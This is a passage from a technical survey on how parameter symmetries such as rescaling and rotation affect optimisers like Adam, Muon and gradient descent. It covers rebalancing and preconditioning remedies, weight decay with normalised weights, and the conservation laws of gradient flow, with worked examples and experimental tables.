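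Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which removes the factors c and 1/c. On the first step, every weight moves by almost exactly η. With η = 0.01, Adam takes (1, 0.9) to (1.01, 0.91) and (10, 0.09) to (10.01, 0.10). The products rise from 0.9 to 0.919 and 1.001, so the second moves about five times as far as the first, compared with 55 times as far under gradient descent.

For the second network to stay equivalent to the first, its a would have had to increase by 0.1 and its b by 0.001, so Adam's equal steps are too small for the large weight and too large for the small one. Kim proves that AdamW keeps two rescaled networks equivalent only if each weight's learning rate is multiplied by the same factor as the weight, and its ε and weight decay are divided by that factor. Setting these values requires knowing how the two networks differ.

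### A limit on standard optimisers

An equivariant optimiser keeps two equivalent networks equivalent after every step. Kim shows that no standard optimiser does this for rescalings when both networks use the same learning rate. The proof applies to any rule that updates a matrix from that matrix's own gradient history, apart from weight decay.

Let Ψ(x) be the update that such a rule computes from a gradient history x. If the matrix is multiplied by c, its gradients become x/c, but its update must become c times larger to preserve the equivalence. An equivariant rule must therefore satisfy

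Ψ(x/c) = cΨ(x)

for every positive c. Smaller gradients would have to produce larger updates.

Most update rules have a degree k, meaning that multiplying the gradients by s multiplies the update by sᵏ. Gradient descent has k = 1. Adam without ε has k = 0, as does Lion, which uses only the sign of an average of gradients. A rule with nonzero updates can be equivariant only if k = −1. Adam with a positive ε has no exact degree, but it isn't equivariant either, because its updates stay bounded as the gradients shrink.

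When one matrix is multiplied by c and its partner is divided by c, the update to the enlarged matrix shrinks by a factor of c¹⁺ᵏ relative to the matrix's size, and the relative update to its partner grows by the same factor. Here k is the degree with which the optimizer's update scales with the gradient, which is 1 for gradient descent and 0 for Adam. For c = 10, the factor is 100 for gradient descent and 10 for Adam.

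Kim also gives two rules to which the theorem doesn't apply. The first divides a gradient by its squared norm. The result has degree −1, but the steps grow as the gradient approaches zero. The second multiplies each gradient by the squared norm of its partner's gradient. In the two-weight model, this raises both a and b by the same proportion, ηp(1 − p)³, so the new product depends only on the old one. But progress near the minimum is very slow because the step shrinks with the cube of the error.

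### The effect on language models

The theorem shows that equivalent networks will diverge, but not that the rescaled one will do worse. To measure the harm, Kim multiplied one matrix of each chosen pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ) and divided its partner by the same number, which is about 100 in the last layer of a 24-layer model. Some runs then used rebalancing, which rescales each pair at regular intervals so that its two matrices have equal norms.

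The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The first three rows are averages over seven random seeds, and the last is a single run.

| Model and optimiser | Not rescaled | Rescaled | Rescaled, then rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million weights, AdamW, query–key pairs only | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 101 million weights, Lion, all pairs | 24.15 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
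| 124 million weights, AdamW, rescaled at a restart | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |
| 1.2 billion weights, AdamW, all pairs | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

In the restart experiment, Kim trained each model for 10,000 steps, cleared the optimiser's running averages, rescaled the weights and trained for another 5,000 steps. Rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart, so a standard evaluation of the checkpoint would not have revealed the problem.

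Part of the harm in the largest model may come from gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients by a common factor when their total norm exceeds a limit, here 1.0. The average norm before clipping was 0.68 in the normal run and 27.8 in the rescaled run, so the enlarged gradients of some matrices caused clipping to shrink the gradients of all the others. Adam cancels a constant factor but not one that changes from step to step.

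Rebalancing did not help when Kim had not imposed an imbalance. In the 101-million-weight model, average perplexity was 22.91 with rebalancing and 22.88 without it. With Lion, full rebalancing could make results worse. In three runs that started without an imposed imbalance, average perplexity was 30.1 when Kim rescaled only the weights and 24.1 when Kim also rescaled Lion's stored average of past gradients. Rescaling only the weights leaves that average out of proportion to the new gradients, which can reverse the sign of an update.

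In a separate set of single runs, rebalancing combined with a penalty on imbalance had little effect unless the imbalance was large. It improved perplexity by 0.01 when the imbalance factor in the last layer was about 10, by 0.35 when it was about 100, and by 3.0 when it was about 1,000.

Imbalance also develops in ordinary training, but the largest example Kim reports is much smaller than the imposed imbalances. In Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices began with nearly equal norms. By the end of training, the norms in some deep layers differed by a factor of about 6.4. Rescaling a balanced pair with c at about 2.5 gives the same ratio, because it multiplies one norm by c and divides the other by c. In Pythia 1B, the norms stayed within about 4% of each other. Kim did not measure how this drift affected the loss, but the experiments with imposed imbalances suggest that it has little effect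 on training speed.

Kim's results therefore matter most to people who edit, merge or convert checkpoints and then continue training. They give much less reason to rebalance weights in a normal training run.

### Rotations are a different test

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, classifies gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo as equivariant under rotations of the space between two matrices, and Adam and Lion as not equivariant. This doesn't contradict Kim's theorem, which also covers gradient descent and Shampoo, because Kim considers rescalings rather than rotations.

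Rotating a pair of weight matrices doesn't change how gradient descent trains the network, but rescaling them generally does. If a loss depends on U and V only through UVᵀ, replacing U with UM and V with V(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the loss unchanged for any invertible M. The gradient with respect to U changes from G to G(M⁻¹)ᵀ. Gradient descent keeps the two networks equivalent only if this gradient transforms the same way as U, which requires (M⁻¹)ᵀ = M. Rotations and reflections meet this condition, but a rescaling M = cI with c ≠ ±1 does not, because its inverse transpose is I/c.

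Muon keeps the singular vectors of the averaged gradient matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so rotating the gradient rotates the result in the same way. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices built from past gradients, and these matrices rotate along with the gradients. Adam squares each gradient entry separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates.

Singh illustrates Adam's failure with the loss ½(u·v)², where u and v are vectors of two weights that both start at (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and leaves their product at 1. With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes the product to 0.81 from either start. One step of Adam takes it to 0.81 from the first start and 0.74 from the second, because from the second it moves both coordinates of each vector instead of one.

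| Optimiser | Swaps and sign flips | Rotations | Rescalings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shampoo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam with one scale shared by all weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam and Lion | Yes | No | No |

Kim's theorem applies to Muon, although Kim does not discuss it. Muon's update stays the same when the gradient is multiplied by a constant, so it has degree 0.

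Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47 to test whether rotations affect training. Both transformers in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. Control pairs differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷. After one step of Adam, the outputs of rotated pairs differed by about four orders of magnitude more than those of control pairs. By the end of training, their query–key products were 56% apart. With ordinary gradient descent, rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. With Muon, rotated pairs eventually separated, but so did the controls, which suggests that the cause was rounding errors rather than a broken symmetry.

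Equivariance to rotations does not by itself make training faster. Another experiment tested optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The version of Adam with one shared scale needed about eight times as many steps as ordinary Adam to fit the data. Adam's separate scales break the symmetry, but they also give larger steps to weights with small gradients.

### Remedies that move the weights

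Some remedies move the weights to a better point on their orbit, while others change how the optimiser computes its steps.

| Remedy | What it computes | Extra cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Norms of the two matrices in each pair | One pass over the paired weights every 50 to 100 steps | Balances whole matrices |
| ENorm | Norms of the weights into and out of each neuron | One pass over the weights per cycle | Balances individual neurons |
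| Teleportation | Equivalent weights with a larger gradient | Several gradient calculations per move | Can increase the imbalance |
| Path-SGD | Squared weights along all paths through each weight | One extra pass forwards and backwards per step, on a single input | Equivariant for ReLU rescalings |
| Natural gradient | Inverse of the Fisher matrix | n² matrix entries for n weights, unless approximated | Same change of function for small steps |
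| Symmetry-aware preconditioner | Parts of the gradient along and across each orbit | One pass over each pair per step | Equivariant for the symmetries it includes |
| Adapter preconditioner | Inverse of one r × r matrix per factor | Small when the rank r is small | Equivariant for all invertible changes between the factors |

Rebalancing divides A by √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and multiplies B by the same number, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. If A = 10 and B = 0.1, that number is 10, so both weights become 1. Kim's gentler version applies only part of the correction. At its usual setting, each application replaces the ratio of the norms with its square root, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 after one application and 10 after two.

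Rebalancing two equivalent checkpoints can also make them train identically, because both then start from exactly the same numbers, provided the optimiser's running averages are cleared or rescaled to match. Kim tested this on the 774-million-weight GPT-2 by dividing the query matrices by 8 and multiplying the key matrices by 8. After 200 further updates, the edited model and a rebalanced copy made different top predictions at 7.3% of positions. When Kim rebalanced the edited model before resuming training, there was no difference.

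Comparing whole matrices can miss imbalances between neurons. Suppose one ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, while another has 0.1 and 10. The two layers have equal norms, so Kim's method leaves the weights unchanged. ENorm, which Pierre Stock and colleagues introduced in 2019, balances each neuron separately and would set all four weights to 1. In a deep network, balancing one layer changes the balance of the layers next to it, so ENorm repeats the process and approaches the equivalent network with the smallest total squared weight.

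Bo Zhao and colleagues proposed teleportation in 2022. It searches the orbit for a point with a larger gradient, moves the weights there and resumes gradient descent. In the two-weight model, the squared gradient length is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), which grows without limit as the weights become more unequal, so teleportation moves them away from balance. It uses the speedup that gradient flow predicts, but it helps only while the step size remains stable at the new point.

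### Remedies that change the step

Path-SGD, which Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues introduced in 2015 for ReLU networks, divides each weight's gradient by a sum over all the paths from input to output that use the weight. Each path contributes the product of its other weights, squared. The two-weight model has a single path, so the method divides the gradient of a by b² and the gradient of b by a². The step becomes

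a → a(1 + η(1 − p)/p), b → b(1 + η(1 − p)/p).

Both weights change by the same proportion, which depends only on the product p. With η = 0.5, the weight pairs (1, 0.9) and (10, 0.09) both reach a product of 1.003 after one step.

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so that step size is measured by the change in the outputs rather than in the weights. The Fisher matrix is zero along every symmetry direction, so it has no ordinary inverse. Using a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions, gives the two-weight model a step of η(1 − p)(b, a)/(a² + b²). To first order, this step changes the product by η(1 − p) at every point of the orbit.

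Programs often add a constant to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to make it invertible, which brings back some of the dependence on scale. With a constant of 1, the product moves at 67% of the intended speed near (1, 1) and at 99% near (10, 0.1). The exact method is also impractical for large models because the full Fisher matrix is too big. For GPT-2 small, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries.

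Shirodkar modifies existing optimisers to account for known symmetries. For a pair of ReLU layers, the method separates each weight matrix's norm from its direction and works with the logarithms of the two norms. Rescaling changes the difference between these logarithms but not their sum. The optimiser can therefore adapt its steps as usual for the sum and the two directions, and either handle the difference separately or keep it fixed. The extra computation is proportional to the number of weights in the pair.

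The method needs different base optimisers for different symmetries. Muon works well with rotations of attention heads, but it removes the differences in scale that the method needs for individual channels, so Shirodkar uses a version of Adam for rescalings. This version reached a validation loss of 1.71 on an image model, compared with 2.12 for AdamW. In a language model trained long after it had fitted its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 instead of 5.88. These comparisons change how several symmetries are treated at once, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from correcting imbalance.

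Low-rank adapters are particularly unbalanced at the start, when B = 0. If A is ten times larger, the first step of gradient descent changes BA by 100 times as much, because the gradient with respect to B is ten times larger and the updated B is multiplied by the larger A. With Adam, the first step changes BA by about ten times as much.

One remedy is to precondition each factor with the other, as in ScaledGD, which Tian Tong and colleagues published in 2021. The step for B becomes G_B(AAᵀ)⁻¹, where G_B is the gradient of B. If B becomes BM and A becomes M⁻¹A, the gradient becomes G_B(M⁻¹)ᵀ and the inverse becomes Mᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹M. Their product is G_B(AAᵀ)⁻¹M, so the step transforms in the same way as B. For an adapter of rank 8, ScaledGD only inverts 8 × 8 matrices. However, the corresponding matrix for A's step, BᵀB, has no inverse when B = 0, so the first step needs an exception or a small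 added constant. Jui-Nan Yen and colleagues developed a related adaptive optimiser for adapters in 2025.

Removing the dependence on scale does not guarantee a better result. Singh tested a ScaledGD-style preconditioner on the 40 × 40 matrix problem. The solution it found had a relative error of 0.61, slightly worse than Adam's 0.57 and much worse than the 0.20 of Adam with one shared scale.

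## Step size and weight decay for normalised weights

Batch normalisation makes a neuron's incoming weights w scale-invariant, so f(cw) = f(w) for every c > 0 without changing any other weights. The orbit of w is the ray from the origin through w, so only the direction of w affects the function. The length of w still affects training because it determines how far each step turns w.

If batch normalisation follows the first weight of the model f(x) = abx, only the sign of a still matters. Showing a gradual change of direction therefore takes two inputs. Let

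f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂)/√(a² + b²),

where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The denominator is the standard deviation of the numerator, as in batch normalisation. If the target is x₁, half the mean squared error is L = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between w = (a, b) and the a-axis.

### Why plain gradient steps slow down

Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so multiplying w by c divides the gradient by c.

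A gradient step therefore moves at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras

‖w − η∇L‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Plain gradient steps can only make w longer. Let G be the length of the gradient at the point on the ray through w where ‖w‖ = 1. At w, the gradient has length G/‖w‖, and a step turns w by about ηG/‖w‖² radians. The effective step size is therefore η/‖w‖², as van Laarhoven pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017). In the example, a step with η = 0.1 takes (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), a turn of about 0.1 radians. With the same η, a step takes (0, 10) to (0.01, 10), a turn of about 0.001 radians, although both starting points give the same function.

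If G stays constant, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G² per step. With η = 0.1, G = 1 and an initial length of 1, the effective step size falls 14-fold over 10,000 steps. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports a similar decline in the first layer of an image classifier, tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. ‖w‖ grows only because the steps have finite size. Gradient flow conserves a² + b² in this example, just as it conserves a² − b² in the model abx.

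### The equilibrium under weight decay

Weight decay with coefficient λ also multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. The squared length then changes as

‖w‖² → (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

For small ηλ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² and the gradient adds η²G²/‖w‖². These balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

When w is longer than its equilibrium length, decay shortens it more than the gradient steps lengthen it, so it shrinks, and when it is shorter, it grows. At equilibrium, w turns by ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ) radians per step, whatever the size of the gradient or the initial length of w. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

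Van Laarhoven derived the fourth-root law for the length by assuming that training had converged. (The paper gives the resulting effective step size as proportional to √(η/λ), but its formulas imply √(ηλ).) Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, objected that weights that keep turning by a constant angle have not converged. They proved that the length still settles, provided that the average of G² changes slowly. With momentum α, the angle becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)). For the image classifier ResNet-50 with η = 0.2, λ = 0.0001 and α = 0.9, this predicts 0.0046 radians per step, which is close to the angles they measured in one of its layers.

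Reaching equilibrium can take a long time. Suppose η drops from 0.1 to 0.01 while λ stays at 0.0005. The angle per step first falls tenfold, then rises to a new equilibrium that is √10, or 3.2, times smaller than the old one. To reach it, w must shrink by a factor of 10^¼, or 1.78. Because decay shrinks w so little per step, this takes at least 115,000 steps without momentum, or about 11,500 with momentum of 0.9. When Wan and colleagues cut η tenfold three times during training, the angles reached their predicted value after the first cut but not after the other two. Dividing the weights by 10^¼ at each cut solved the problem, and this rescaling doesn't change the function.

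### Why weight decay does not restrict the function

In the model abx, an L2 penalty pulls the product ab below its target. In the normalised example, however, the weights (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) compute the same function, although their sums of squares are 25 and 0.25. Shrinking the weights can make the penalty arbitrarily small for any function the model can compute, so the penalty does not favour one function over another.

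Changing λ affects the length of the weights and therefore the speed of learning. In van Laarhoven's experiments with gradient descent, the best η was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if mainly the product ηλ matters. Weight decay can improve accuracy on new data because the speed of learning influences which function training finds. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* concludes that the effective step size explains nearly all of this benefit in networks with batch normalisation.

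Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, prove that a growing step size can replace weight decay. Multiplying the weights by ρ has the same effect on the functions the network later computes as multiplying the step size η by ρ⁻². Without momentum, training with constant η and weight decay λ therefore gives the same function at every step as training without decay while η grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)⁻² per step, apart from a small correction at the start. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the growth is 0.01% per step, or a factor of 22,000 over 100,000 steps. The weights grow too, but normalisation removes the effect of their size. Li and Arora trained a residual network this way, raising η by 48% per pass through the data, and got results similar to those of standard training.

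*Position* (2025) uses the same equivalence to test formulas meant to predict a network's error on new data. Scaling up the weights changes the value of any formula that depends on their size, while the actual error stays the same.

Normalisation and weight decay can also prevent convergence when used together. As θ approaches 0 in the example above, the gradient vanishes while decay keeps shortening w. Once ‖w‖² falls below η/2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error, and the direction of w moves away from it again. Li and Arora give a toy problem in which either technique alone reaches zero training error but using both does not. Reducing η over time helps avoid this.

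### Adam and the balance between layers

Because Adam rescales each gradient, the length of its step depends on neither G nor ‖w‖. Ignoring momentum, a step on n weights has length η√n and turns w by η√n/‖w‖. The effective step size is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². In AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient, the balance is 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²n. This gives

‖w‖² = ηn/(2λ),

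and the angle is again √(2ηλ). Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, show that momentum β multiplies the angle by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 for β = 0.9.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, compared two AdamW runs with the same product ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices they examined had about twice the norm in the second run, as the formula predicts.

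The older way of combining Adam with an L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient before Adam rescales it. The equilibrium angle then depends on the size of the gradient, which differs between layers. In an image classifier that Kosson and colleagues trained this way, some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others. With AdamW, all layers turned at similar speeds and accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. Forcing the layers to turn equally fast under the older method roughly closed the accuracy gap. This suggests weight decay helps partly by letting all layers share one step size, which is difficult when paired weights are out of balance.

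Kosson and colleagues tested whether turning speed explains the benefit of weight decay. They removed the decay, fixed the length of each neuron's weights and turned them by the predicted equilibrium angle on average.

| Task and measure | AdamW | Without decay | Fixed length and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on small photographs, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3%; 72.5% after tuning |
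| GPT-2 with 124 million weights, loss | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| German–English translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0; 34.7 after tuning |

The translation model failed at first because its original λ was too small for the model to reach equilibrium during training. The formula therefore gave a much smaller angle than the original model had used while learning. Fixing the length also reduced the need for warmup, the common practice of starting with a small step size and raising it gradually.

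### Which transformer matrices are scale-invariant

Few matrices in a transformer are exactly scale-invariant. Query and key matrices are scale-invariant if the model normalises each query and key before computing attention scores (QK-Norm). Without QK-Norm, scaling up either matrix makes the attention more concentrated.

Most other matrices take their input from a normalisation layer instead of feeding directly into one. Doubling an attention output matrix doubles that block's contribution to the residual stream but leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The next normalisation can cancel a change in the size of the whole stream, but not a change in the size of one contribution. In a SwiGLU layer, the gate matrix's output passes through a function that does not double its output when its input doubles. Doubling the final output matrix changes the predicted probabilities.

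For these matrices, the gradient can have a component along w, which acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative. Kosson and colleagues still found that turning speeds in GPT-2 were often close to the prediction for scale-invariant weights.

Wen and colleagues argue that fixing a matrix's norm need not restrict the model, because the gains of the preceding normalisation layer can supply the missing scale. The gains compensate for a change in the matrix's scale, but they do not make the matrix itself scale-invariant. They also cannot adjust the scales of several matrices independently if those matrices share the same gains. In a SwiGLU layer, for example, the gate and up matrices share gains, although their sizes affect the output differently.

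### Training with fixed norms

Van Laarhoven had already tried resetting the weights to length 1 after every step, and λ then had almost no effect on test error except at large values. Wen and colleagues apply a similar constraint to the attention and feedforward matrices of language models. Their method, Hyperball, takes the update u from an ordinary optimiser and computes

W → R · normalise(W − ηR · normalise(u)),

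where R is the initial norm of W and "normalise" divides a matrix by its norm. If u is perpendicular to W, each small step turns W by about η radians, so the programmer sets the turning speed directly. Embeddings and gains stay unconstrained.

Hyperball fixes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes MuonSphere and SSO, which fix the largest singular value instead. The method in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fixes the Frobenius norm but adds learnable magnitudes. That paper also describes Modular Manifolds, a 2025 method that keeps matrices on the Stiefel manifold, where their columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Fixing the Frobenius norm of an N × N matrix takes on the order of N² operations, while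 an exact projection based on singular values generally takes on the order of N³.

In models with 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues estimate that AdamW would need 20–30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. These estimates imply that Muon with weight decay would need roughly 9–18% more text to match Muon with Hyperball, which is the gain from the constraint alone. An 8-billion-weight model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but that comparison changed the optimiser as well as the constraint. Hyperball also made the best η more stable across model sizes. From 4 to 512 layers, the best η varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

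The gains are smaller in some other comparisons. The first two rows below come from a public benchmark that Wen and colleagues report. The others come from *HyperTransfer*, in which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned the peak step size separately for each method.

| Comparison | Loss with weight decay | Loss with fixed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.2790 after 5,625 steps | 3.2741 after 4,875 steps |
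| Muon, 3,325 steps | 3.2790 | 3.2782 |
| Muon, η falls to zero | 3.217 | 3.213 |
| Muon, η falls to 10% of its peak | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| Muon, effective step size falls to 4.7% of its peak | 3.238 | 3.221 |

The last two rows use the same weight-decay run. Its η fell to 10% of the peak, but its effective step size, which also depends on the changing norms, fell to an average of 4.7%. With fixed norms, the two percentages are equal. Once Yuan and colleagues matched the final effective step size, the fixed-norm run did better. They then adjusted η in ordinary Muon so that its effective step sizes matched those of the fixed-norm run, and computed its gradients at weights rescaled to the fixed norm. It reached the same loss of 3.221 with its norms free to change, so the improvement does not require fixed norms.

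Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this explanation more broadly. They trained models with very different step sizes and norms but the same ratio η/‖W‖ at every step. Across 26 comparisons, the average difference between loss curves over training had a median of 0.0025 and was always below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. They also matched the loss curve of an AdamW run with weight decay to within 0.005 by adjusting η in a run without weight decay.

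Scale invariance alone cannot explain such close agreement. Removing QK-Norm raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the normalisation gains as well raised it to 0.0184, even though fixing them brings the model closer to scale invariance. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Fixed norms can also slow early training. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon with Hyperball starts more slowly than Muon with weight decay and overtakes it later. With a constant η, ordinary Muon's effective step size shrinks as the weights grow, while Hyperball's stays nearly constant. Larger steps cause more oscillation in steep directions at first, but Wen and colleagues argue that they also make faster progress along flatter ones, and that this progress shows in the loss once η falls. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, reducing η sooner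 made Hyperball faster early on but could worsen later results, so fixed norms still require a carefully chosen schedule.

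## Predicting which equivalent solution training reaches

Every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 solves the two-weight model, so the loss alone does not determine where training ends. With infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine the endpoint, because training conserves the imbalance between the two weights. Finite steps, weight decay and noise all change the imbalance, usually slowly, and one can calculate the change for the two-weight model.

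### What infinitely small steps conserve

Let g = ab − 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga. Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2gab, so the imbalance a² − b² stays constant.

At the starting point (2, 0), the imbalance a² − b² is 4. Training must end where ab = 1 and the imbalance is still 4, so a² − 1/a² = 4. This gives a² = 2 + √5 and the endpoint (2.058, 0.486). The point (−2.058, −0.486) also satisfies both equations, but training cannot reach it. The sum a + b starts at 2 and changes at the rate −g(a + b), so it cannot change sign.

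The same argument works for a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. Rescaling moves the weights in the direction (w, −v) without changing the loss, so w·∇_wL = v·∇_vL. These products determine how fast ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² change, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron in ReLU and linear networks of any depth. For convolutional layers, they proved that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers stays constant.

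Training can make layers nearly equal in relative terms while conserving the imbalance between them. If the two-weight model starts at (0.1, 0.01), the first weight is ten times the second, but the imbalance is only 0.0099, so training ends at (1.002, 0.998). Du and colleagues saw this in a three-layer ReLU network whose squared layer norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 small steps they were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two rose only from about 9 to 9.9, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2. Zhao and colleagues note that common ways of choosing the starting weights allow only a small range of imbalances, so training reaches only a small part of each valley.

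When two matrices are multiplied directly, as in f(x) = UVᵀx, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix UᵀU − VᵀV. An attention head has two conserved matrices of this kind, W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_OW_Oᵀ. Each is symmetric, so in a head of width 64 each has 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 independent entries. The corresponding family of symmetries has 64 × 64 = 4,096 dimensions, so nearly half of those dimensions have no conserved quantity.

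### Why rotations have no conservation law

In physics, Noether's theorem assigns a conserved quantity to each continuous symmetry of a system, such as angular momentum for rotation. The theorem applies to systems with inertia, but gradient flow has none. In gradient flow, a symmetry with velocity v only guarantees that v·∇L = 0, so the weights never move in the direction v.

This gives a conserved quantity if v points along the gradient of some function. For rescaling, v = (a, −b) is the gradient of ½(a² − b²). If a rotation turned only one pair of weights, the angle of that pair would be conserved in the same way. But in a linear layer with two hidden neurons, each row of U and V is a pair of weights, and a rotation turns all the rows at once. Zhao and colleagues show that under gradient flow the rows' angular momenta then only have to add up to zero, where a row's angular momentum is its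 squared length times its turning rate.

This condition still allows a net rotation. Suppose two rows have squared lengths 1 and 2. The first can turn 20 degrees while the second turns −10 degrees. If the squared lengths then swap, the first can turn −10 degrees while the second turns 20. Both rows have now turned 10 degrees in total, although every move was perpendicular to the joint rotation.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* works through an example in which 2 × 2 matrices U and V must learn UVᵀ = I. The problem has four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws. If the conserved matrix has diagonal entries 4 and 0, U must end training with singular values 2.058 and 1, and V with 0.486 and 1. The conservation laws do not determine a rotation or reflection common to U and V. This also depends on the starting weights, but finding it requires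 following the whole training path.

The study also proves that every conservation law comes from at least a local symmetry, because moving the weights along the gradient of the conserved quantity leaves the loss unchanged. This addresses a question left open in the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

Momentum gives the weights a kind of inertia, which changes which quantities are conserved. Rotations preserve the speed of the weights, so Noether's theorem applies to them. With constant friction τ, the angular momentum multiplied by e^(τt) stays constant. Rescaling changes the speed, and a² − b² is no longer conserved exactly. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) searches for more general conservation laws that involve the velocities and time as well as the weights.

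### Are there other conserved quantities?

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, gave a method for counting the independent conservation laws. It starts with all the directions in which the gradient can point for any dataset, then adds the directions that can be reached by combining moves along them. The number of laws is the number of weights minus the dimension of the space these directions span.

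In a two-layer linear network, the entries of UᵀU − VᵀV determine every conservation law if the matrix formed by stacking U and V has full rank. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has exactly one conservation law per hidden neuron, provided that no weights are zero and no two neurons share an activation boundary. Marcotte and colleagues left the question open for deeper networks, although their numerical checks found no further laws.

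*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* proves that the matrices above account for all the conservation laws of an attention layer without rotary embeddings, near weights with full rank and distinct query–key products. It also covers deep networks with activations of the form zʳ, provided that rescaling accounts for all but finitely many of their equivalent weights. In these networks, gradient flow conserves, for each neuron, the squared norm of its incoming weights and bias minus r times the squared norm of its outgoing weights.

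These results concern quantities that stay constant for every dataset, but a particular dataset can add more such quantities. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no parameter symmetry, but if its only training example is the input (1, 1), both weights always receive the same gradient, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. With a target of 2, training from (3, 0) must end at (2.5, −0.5).

### What finite steps change

One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a + b by 1 − ηg and a − b by 1 + ηg. It therefore multiplies the imbalance, which is the product of the two, by exactly

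1 − η²g².

The table shows the effect for training from (2, 0). The last two columns give the largest curvature at the endpoint and the largest curvature at which that step size is stable.

| Step size η | Final imbalance | Endpoint | Curvature | Limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 4 | (2.058, 0.486) | 4.47 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | (2.044, 0.489) | 4.42 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | (1.832, 0.546) | 3.65 | 5 |
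| 0.6 | 0.11 | (1.029, 0.972) | 2.00 | 3.33 |

With η = 0.1, the conservation law predicts the endpoint to within 1%. With η = 0.6, the predicted endpoint is unstable. The product overshoots to 2.4 on the first step, and the large errors that follow remove almost all of the imbalance. If a step is so large that η|g| exceeds √2, the imbalance grows in size instead.

In wider models, even small steps do not always favour balance. One step changes a neuron's imbalance by η² times the difference between the squared gradient lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights. For example, the model v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with target x₁ + x₂ and independent inputs of variance 1, has a balanced neuron at v = 1 and w = (1, 0). Only w₂ has a nonzero gradient there, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to (1, 0.1) and creates an imbalance of 0.01.

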